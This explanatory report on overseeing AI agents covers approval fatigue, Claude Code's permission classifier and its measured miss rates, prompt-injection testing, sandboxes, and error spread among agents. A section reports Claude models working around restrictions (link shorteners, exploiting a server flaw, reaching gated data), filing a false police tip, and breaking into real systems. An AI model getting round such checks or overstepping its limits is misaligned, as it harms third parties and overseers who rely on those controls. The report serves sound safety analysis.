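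A sound plan can also fail in execution. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. Someone who approved a plan to look up and compare the prices could not have foreseen that the agent would estimate one.

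In a second study, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when a flowchart showed them the process, and 65% when a list showed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for part of the difference.

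Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error.

### Finding defects in finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not detect. The researchers explained in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

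This catch rate is much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The two figures measure different things, since this one is for subtle code defects and Anthropic's is for clearly dangerous commands. But the participants who reviewed code could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent before deciding.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required checks, but the extra steps often could not have revealed the defect. In a task to calculate a customer's balance, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its work, would not necessarily expose this error. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

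In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants tested a risk relevant to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that revealed the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 of the 35 cases, but in the other five they had the evidence and did not see what it meant. They went on to fix the defect in 26 cases, and two more fixes came by other routes. The developers Dhanorkar studied also relied on tests, and sometimes treated a pass as a guarantee that the code was correct.

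Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents did not help. Participants spent longer on the tasks in which they found the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it.

A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. Results improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions turned out. Feedback, practice or both may have helped. The tasks were also short and artificial, and one participant admitted making less effort because the stakes felt low.

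### What approval costs

Every approval takes up the person's time, and the agent may sit idle until the answer comes. As with checking a draft, whether this pays depends on the time it costs (v), the share of harmful actions the person catches (c) and the time each one wastes (L). If q is the probability that an action is harmful, approval saves time when

v < q × c × L.

Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause damage that takes 40 hours to repair. If people catch 17% of harmful actions, as the testers did early in a session, each approval prompt saves an average of 24 seconds of repair time. At 5%, the rate after 50 prompts, it saves about seven seconds. Someone who spends ten seconds on each prompt would therefore save time early in the session but lose time later. If the damage would take 400 hours to repair, each prompt saves more than a minute even at the 5% rate, so approval makes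 most sense for the few actions that could do great harm.

The gain in output from dropping manual approval is uncertain. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted the classifier produce about 25% more pull requests. But they chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive already or had work that suited long unattended runs. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the pull requests or the time other people spend reviewing them. Anthropic describes two companies, Adobe and Nuro, where agents work without asking for approval of each action and engineers review the finished pull requests instead.

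On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so new sessions for most of those users no longer start with manual approval of each action.

Asking people to approve fewer actions may help them catch more errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. After 300 harmless requests, the second reviewer is likely to approve whatever comes next. This argument comes from a model, not a study of people, but it is consistent with the decline Anthropic measured. Choosing which five actions to send is difficult, because reviewers may disagree about risk. Those who labeled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky.

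A company can plant known errors in an agent's output to measure what share its reviewers catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. The paper also recommends choosing reviewers who have the expertise to judge the output and do not benefit from its approval. In the refund task, that rules out an employee whose bonus depends on how many requests the agent closes.

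## What do limits on an agent's actions prevent, and what do they cost?

Under bounded autonomy, limits on the agent replace a person's approval of each action. A limit can make a harmful action less likely, less damaging, or both, but nearly every limit also blocks some legitimate work.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score as 1 minus risk, where risk is the probability of a violation times its average severity. If an agent would break a rule on 2% of tasks, always with high severity (1 on their scale), its risk is 0.02. A check that stops 83% of the violations lowers the probability to 0.34% and the risk to 0.0034. A limit that keeps every violation at low severity (0.25) leaves the probability at 2% but lowers the risk to 0.005. Using both lowers the risk to 0.00085.

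### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Chance of a harmful action | Harm if one happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Lower outside the sandbox | Lower | Setup, and tasks that need outside access |
| Tool and data permissions | Lower | Lower | Tasks that need a missing tool |
| Spending cap | Mostly unchanged | Lower | Large or numerous legitimate payments wait |
| Step or time budget | Lower in each run | Lower | Long tasks stop unfinished |
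| Reversible actions | Unchanged | Lower, if someone notices in time | Delay before results become final |
| Stop rule | Lower once it triggers | Lower | Some legitimate runs end early |
| Permission classifier | Lower | Unchanged for whatever gets through | False alarms and extra tokens |
| Escalation | Lower, if the right cases reach a person | Lower, if the costliest cases do | The person's time |

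A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent runs its commands. According to Staufer and colleagues, Claude Code's sandbox cuts shell commands off from the network and from other files, and the agent can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. An agent in such a sandbox can still delete the wrong file in that folder, but it can't upload the file to a public website. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that the sandbox also reduces permission prompts by 84%. The drawback is maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and anything requiring network access breaks the isolation, according to Anthropic.

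Permissions determine which tools and data an agent can use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that investigates software incidents in read-only mode. It writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. The paper also describes a company that gives its agent the same access rights as the employee it works for. In a supervisor-worker system, each worker can have its own permissions. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for drug discovery. It removes tools from each worker's list according to the worker's role, so a worker that searches the literature can't start expensive molecular simulations. The software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the worker following an instruction.

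The retailer's $100 limit on each refund caps the loss from a single mistake, and its $5,000 daily limit caps the loss if the agent misreads the policy and pays everyone. But the daily limit can also block legitimate refunds. If 200 legitimate requests arrive in one day and the average refund is $40, they come to $8,000, and the limit stops the agent after about 125 of them.

Step budgets also lower the chance of an error, because a shorter run has fewer steps where one can happen. If each step has a 1% chance of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one is about 10% in a 10-step run and about 63% in a 100-step run. Splitting a 100-step job into ten runs helps only if somebody catches the mistakes between runs.

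Making actions reversible reduces the harm from mistakes but doesn't prevent them. The test software for *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval for coding agents, rolls back a blocked command and tells the agent why. The retailer could hold each refund for a day before the money leaves its account. Customers would wait longer, and the hold would help only if someone reviewed the refunds during that day.

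A stop rule ends a run, or hands it to a person, when a specified event occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for the company's own model tests. When a classifier flags a model for trying to escape the test environment, or for unexpectedly obtaining internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task keeps the model from trying again after the action is blocked.

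### How Claude Code's permission classifier works

Claude Code's permission classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is now the starting mode in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Before the agent reads a web page, file or other tool result, a separate probe scans it for planted instructions. If the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning.
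2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules immediately allow safe operations such as reading and searching files. Narrow permissions that the user has granted also apply. Auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also pass without review, because programmers can inspect them in the version history.
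4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of other agents. The classifier is itself a language model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
5. The first stage gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a second stage reads the same material and reasons about it. This stage compares the action with more than 20 block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
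6. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running with no user to ask, it shuts down.

The block rules cover actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and releasing software without review. A user can authorize many of these by asking for them clearly. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code, passwords or other private data to outside parties, even at the user's request. To do this, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Anthropic says companies can also add their own absolute prohibitions.

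Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to classify a bad action as safe. It also withholds tool results, to keep hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic included both, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But without them, the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some more context, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work.

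When a supervisor agent delegates a task, the worker agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the supervisor invented would look authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the instruction before the worker starts, and can refuse it. It reviews the worker's actions again when the worker finishes, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the results.

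### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Type of mistake | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

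Adding the second stage lets more dangerous actions through but causes far fewer false alarms. In a session of 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, and the two stages together about one. The 17% miss rate comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not asked it to overwrite the project's history.

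Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. With these error rates, the classifier blocks about 83 of them along with about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six is correct. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only a single retry after a false alarm. False alarms also make counts of blocked actions hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 actions.

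In later tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions in web pages and files, running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier contributed little to this result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when the newest models ran without it. The equivalent check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made more difference, lowering the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned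 this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its check.

### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting outdated files. The user's general aim was clear, but the request could leave open exactly which items the agent was allowed to touch. The researchers had defined the permitted items in advance, and there were similar items beside them that the agent had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

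This is so much higher than Anthropic's 17% for two main reasons. First, more than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. People can usually reverse such edits in ordinary programming, but some of the files in the test recorded the state of the simulated systems, so editing them had the same effect as running a command.

Second, the remaining cases were unusually hard. The classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and blocked 32% of the authorized ones. Judging them correctly would often have required information about who owned a particular job or file, which tends to be in the tool results that Anthropic withholds. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. Those cases may be easier to recognize as dangerous, since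 somebody had already noticed them.

Ji and colleagues say the two figures are not directly comparable. Neither estimates how often auto mode lets harm through in ordinary work, which also depends on how often agents attempt something harmful. The test used one model in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. The test still suggests that a vague request is a poor basis for bounded autonomy. With no permission check, the agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely, and auto mode raised this only to 32.8%.

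### Escalating the least confident 20%

Escalation can direct a person's time to the cases most likely to be wrong, if the agent can identify them. Suppose the refund agent would get 20 of the 200 requests wrong, and it hands the 40 it is least confident about to a clerk, who handles them correctly. If its confidence is no better than chance, those 40 contain only four of the 20 failures, and the agent still gets 10% of the other 160 wrong. If its confidence perfectly separates successes from failures, the clerk gets all 20 failures and the agent handles the other 160 correctly.

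Real agents fall in between. The first column below uses Rabanser and colleagues' score for how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. The middle rows assume that confidence follows two bell curves of the same width, one for successes and one for failures.

| Separation score | Failures removed | Failures left in 160 | Clerk's time per failure removed |
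|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 4 | 16 | 60 minutes |
| 0.54 | 5 | 15 | About 50 minutes |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 24 minutes |
| 0.90 | 15 | 5 | 16 minutes |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 20 | 0 | 12 minutes |

In the Princeton study, the most accurate agent scored 0.54 at separating its successes from its failures, and the best agent on that measure scored 0.75. In every row of the table, the clerk spends four hours on escalated refunds, at six minutes each. Checking all 200 drafts and catching 70% of the errors would take about eight hours and remove 14 failures, or about 35 minutes per failure removed. Escalation is therefore a better use of the clerk's time than checking every draft if the agent scores 0.75, but a worse one if it scores 0.54.

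Escalating only when the agent has low confidence misses every mistake it is confident about. Some companies Pan and colleagues interviewed send low-confidence outputs to experts and also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Escalation can also depend on the stakes. Sending every refund above $100 to a clerk works even if the agent's confidence doesn't predict its accuracy, because the remaining errors are small.

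Agents also stop on their own initiative. Anthropic found in February 2026 that Claude Code stops to ask what the user wants over twice as often when a task is very complex as when it is very simple. The most common reason, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice of approaches. Another 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

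### How companies limit deployed agents

Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Among the 60 deployed systems with data on this question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a workflow fixed in advance. For example, one agent that helps doctors obtain insurance approval always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks, and chooses only how to do each check. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox with rigorous automated checks.

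Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability to keep their agents controllable. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025, so the step counts may well be higher now.

Anthropic instead looked at individual actions, in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and a person appeared to be involved in 73%. Claude made these classifications and often saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

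### When agents get around their limits

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described cases in which Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In some, it reached data that should have required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but the cases show that blocking one way to get a result can leave others open.

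Another case involved a gap in the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of prohibited actions covers only what its designer thought of, while a list of permitted actions also blocks harmless ones that nobody anticipated. After the incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

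Sandboxes can fail because of setup mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. It later searched about 481 million and found no others as severe.

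Being able to halt an agent quickly limits how long harm continues when other limits fail. It works best alongside limits on each action. Suppose the retailer can stop its agent within 30 seconds of a halt order, and the agent pays a refund every five seconds. The agent would make six more payments, which would cost at most $600 under the $100 limit. But the harm continues until someone notices it and orders the halt. The Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip.

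## How does an error grow or shrink as work passes between agents?

When one agent hands work to another, an error can pass through unchanged or become harder to see, or the next agent can fix it. A small probability model, with round numbers chosen for illustration rather than fitted to data, shows how much each of these matters.

### A chain of steps

If a task has n steps that must all be right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability p^n. Paying a refund takes about four steps, from verifying the customer to sending the money. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it handles 0.9^4 = 65.6% of refunds correctly. To complete a 100-step task 90% of the time, it could make no more than about one error in 950 steps.

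Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

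Ord has since dropped the constant rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. But Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance falls from 5.5% at the first step to 3.5% after ten steps, even though the chance for each task stays the same, because most of the runs still going are on easy tasks.

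Real agents' success rates differ from p^n for several reasons. Agents sometimes correct their own errors, which makes p^n too low. Steps also differ in reliability. If three steps never fail and the fourth fails 40% of the time, the average success rate per step is 90%, so p^n predicts that the task will succeed about 66% of the time, but it actually succeeds 60% of the time.

Errors can also share a cause. If the only source of error is an outdated policy document that spoils every step in 10% of cases, a four-step task succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 65.6% if each step failed independently at the same rate. For a given error rate per step, a chain therefore succeeds more often when errors occur together, although checking and voting become much less useful.

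Finally, p can depend on n. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao found that doubling the number of steps requested always lowered accuracy on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. This is a reason to give each worker agent a short task and only the information it needs.

### Adding a supervisor

Now suppose four workers each add up the refunds for one week, and a supervisor combines their totals into a monthly figure. One wrong total makes the figure wrong. The model needs five quantities besides the number of workers, n:

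- e is the chance that a worker's part is wrong.
- c is the share of wrong parts that the supervisor catches.
- r is the share of caught errors that it repairs (in an earlier section, r was the time a repair takes).
- g is the chance that it spoils a part that was right.
- b is the chance that its instructions are wrong for everyone, for example because it names the wrong month.

A part can end up wrong in two ways. Either the worker got it wrong and the supervisor did not repair it, which has probability e(1 − cr), or the worker got it right and the supervisor spoiled it, which has probability (1 − e)g. All n parts must be right, and so must the instructions, so

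success = (1 − b) × [1 − e(1 − cr) − (1 − e)g]^n.

With four workers who are each wrong 10% of the time, the results are:

| Supervisor | c | r | b | g | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 65.6% |
| Catches 80% of errors and repairs them all | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 92.2% |
| Repairs only half of what it catches | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 78.1% |
| Also gives wrong instructions 5% of the time | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 74.2% |
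| Also spoils 5% of correct work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 61.0% |

A supervisor that catches 80% of errors can therefore do worse than none. Spoiling correct work costs so much because there is nine times as much correct work as wrong work. Even if its instructions are always right (b = 0), the supervisor helps only when

e × c × r > (1 − e) × g.

In the last row, the left side is 0.040 and the right side is 0.045. Better workers make the condition harder to meet. If they are wrong only 2% of the time, this supervisor does more harm than good once it spoils more than 0.8% of correct work.

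The model leaves out coordination overhead, the extra work of running several agents, and doesn't show how far errors spread in practice. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and agents with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These are trace-level estimates, not ratios of failure rates, so they cannot be converted into c or e.

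### How much correct work does a checker spoil?

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, derives the same condition for a checker that reviews each step, and measures its quantities in a business agent made by the company Leni. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the checker caught about 20% of the remaining errors, and about 75% of those were then repaired. The test found no case where the checker spoiled correct work. In the four-worker example, those values raise success from 65.6% to 70.1%. Dastidar works for Leni, so this is a vendor's test of its own product. The checker, a small, separately trained model, rescued only six tasks. When the model that produced the spreadsheet checked its own work instead, it rescued two.

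A model that checks its own work can spoil more correct answers. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models flagged 75.7% of their wrong answers, but also about 25% of their correct ones. After the attempted corrections, 10.8% of the initially wrong answers were right (cr = 0.108) and 3.9% of the initially right answers were wrong (g = 0.039). The paper counts this as a success, but at these rates checking helps only if the initial error rate is above about 27%. In the four-worker example, it would lower success from 65.6% to 58.8%, assuming the same rates applied.

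A designer can't always lower g without also lowering c. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that models' false alarm rate fell by up to 11.5 percentage points after they had carried out the kind of repair they were about to judge. The models had become more lenient without getting better at telling correct work from incorrect work, which usually means they miss more real errors too.

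If the check is repeated with the same c, r and g in every round, accuracy on each part moves toward cr/(cr + g), whatever its starting value. For the supervisor in the last row of the table, that limit is 88.9%, so repeated checks still leave accuracy slightly below the 90% that the workers achieve alone. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) adds that when both the checker and the repairer make mistakes, accuracy can rise for a few rounds and then fall, so the number of rounds matters.

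### Errors become harder to catch downstream

The value of c can fall as work passes from one agent to the next, although the model treats it as fixed. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text, and the fourth reviewed the text without seeing the filings. The researchers planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output. GPT-4o, judging without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of them in that output but only 50.9% in the final report.

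In one case, a false cost figure for Boeing became an 8.3% increase in costs, and then a claim that supply chains were to blame. By then, a reader would have to work backward to find the original number. Detection may also fall partly because some wrong numbers drop out of the text along the way. In a similar chain with no checks, only 60.7% of the wrong numbers reached the final report.

Singh and Pawar then added a program that checked the numbers. When it ran after every handoff, 16.2% of the wrong numbers reached the final report, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end. The check at the end could only flag errors, because no agent remained to correct them, so r was zero by design. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but their experiment is better evidence for checking while an agent can still correct the errors.

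Even the early checks did not always lead to a repair. The program caught a wrong number in 266 cases, and in 87 of them the next agent removed it but did not insert the correct one, so r is about two thirds.

### When the supervisor shares the workers' blind spots

A supervisor that would have made the same mistake as the worker is unlikely to catch it. Suppose each of them misjudges 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so the supervisor catches 90% of the worker's errors. In general, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out,

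chance that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With ρ = 0.25, both are wrong in 3.25% of cases, and c falls from 90% to 67.5%. With perfect repair and no spoiled work, success in the four-worker example falls from 96.1% to 87.6%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. When they trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity, a second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted a false statement. In these tests two models judged the same statements, and the researchers think errors may overlap more when one model checks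 what another has written.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. When models graded other models' answers, they overrated weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

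Adding more checkers helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they provide as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge did better than the panel. The answer chosen by most of 100 people was treated as correct, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements.

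Tests with more clear-cut answers show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the number expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A supervisor that only chooses among those models' answers can't get any of the 17 right.

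A disagreement between a supervisor and the agent it checks doesn't show which one is right. A supervisor that replaces every answer it disagrees with is exactly as accurate as if it had done the work alone. To do better, it needs evidence beyond the two agents' opinions, such as an order record or a test result.

### How a million steps can all go right

Voting can work very well under the right conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure.

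MAKER made each move a separate task for GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Each call contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

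1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With one error per 1,000 answers, a run without voting would almost certainly fail within the first 10,000 moves. A lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three, which MAKER used, gives 99.9%. MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because they tended to come from faulty reasoning. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the model was wrong twice in a row.

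By the same formula, requiring a larger lead lowers accuracy when the model favors a wrong answer on a step. If p is 0.4, a lead of three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and a lead of ten less than 2%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. With GPT-5.2, step-by-step voting solved every puzzle with 224 moves and 96% of those with 288, but none with 255. The cause was a few steps in the 255-move puzzle that the model got wrong more than half the time, rather than its length. Each call saw only the current position, so no later call could undo the mistake.

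Having the model work out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed raised the success rate to 100% on all three puzzles. Different models also struggled with mostly different steps, so mixing models may help more here than it did in the tests of shared errors.

An external check can replace voting when it reliably recognizes a correct step. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), retrying each of n steps until a perfect check accepts it takes as much work as n(1 + v)/(1 − e) model calls on average, where e is the error rate per attempt and v is the work of a check relative to a model call. With 100 steps, a 10% error rate and checks that take as much work as the calls, an error-free result takes the work of about 222 calls. Without checks, the same chain would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. The formula assumes that retries are independent, so it doesn't apply to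 a step that the model always gets wrong.

Most work that companies give to agents lacks some of the conditions that made MAKER succeed. In MAKER, the strategy was known in advance, each step was tiny, and everything an agent needed fit into a short prompt. Answers could be compared by exact match, and the system could sample as many as it liked before committing to a move. Refund agents can vote on an amount before one of them pays it, but they can't make the payment several times and vote on the results. Voting also doesn't help if all the agents read the same wrong purchase date. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that copying the last agent in a chain cannot remove an error that every copy receives from an earlier agent.

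## How does a supervisor with workers compare with a single agent on an equal budget?

On average, a supervisor with workers succeeds about as often as a single agent but takes almost four times as many steps. The result depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues found that a supervisor raised success on financial analysis by 80.8% and halved it on a crafting game. The widely quoted amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 in the previous section also come from this study.

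### Five designs

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one of five designs. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and smaller models such as GPT-5-nano. The study's first version covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and the revised version added two software benchmarks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published it as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

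| Design | How the agents work | Who can catch an agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does the whole task | Only the agent itself |
| Independent | Three agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step merges their results | Nobody else |
| Centralized | A supervisor assigns work to three workers, reads their results and repeats this for up to five rounds | The supervisor |
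| Decentralized | Three agents discuss the task over three rounds and settle on an answer | The other agents |
| Hybrid | A supervisor directs the workers, who can also message one another | The supervisor and the other workers |

The centralized design is a supervisor-worker system. Every design had the same tools and task instructions, and Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for all of them.

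### Results by task

| Task | Single agent | Supervisor with workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

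The logs of individual runs may help explain why the results differ so much. On a financial question about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then the company filings, one source at a time, and didn't cover enough of them. Under a supervisor, one worker covered news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. No worker needed another's results to begin, and the supervisor combined their findings at the end. The gain appeared with all three companies' models and was largest for Google's, which went from 28% to 74%.

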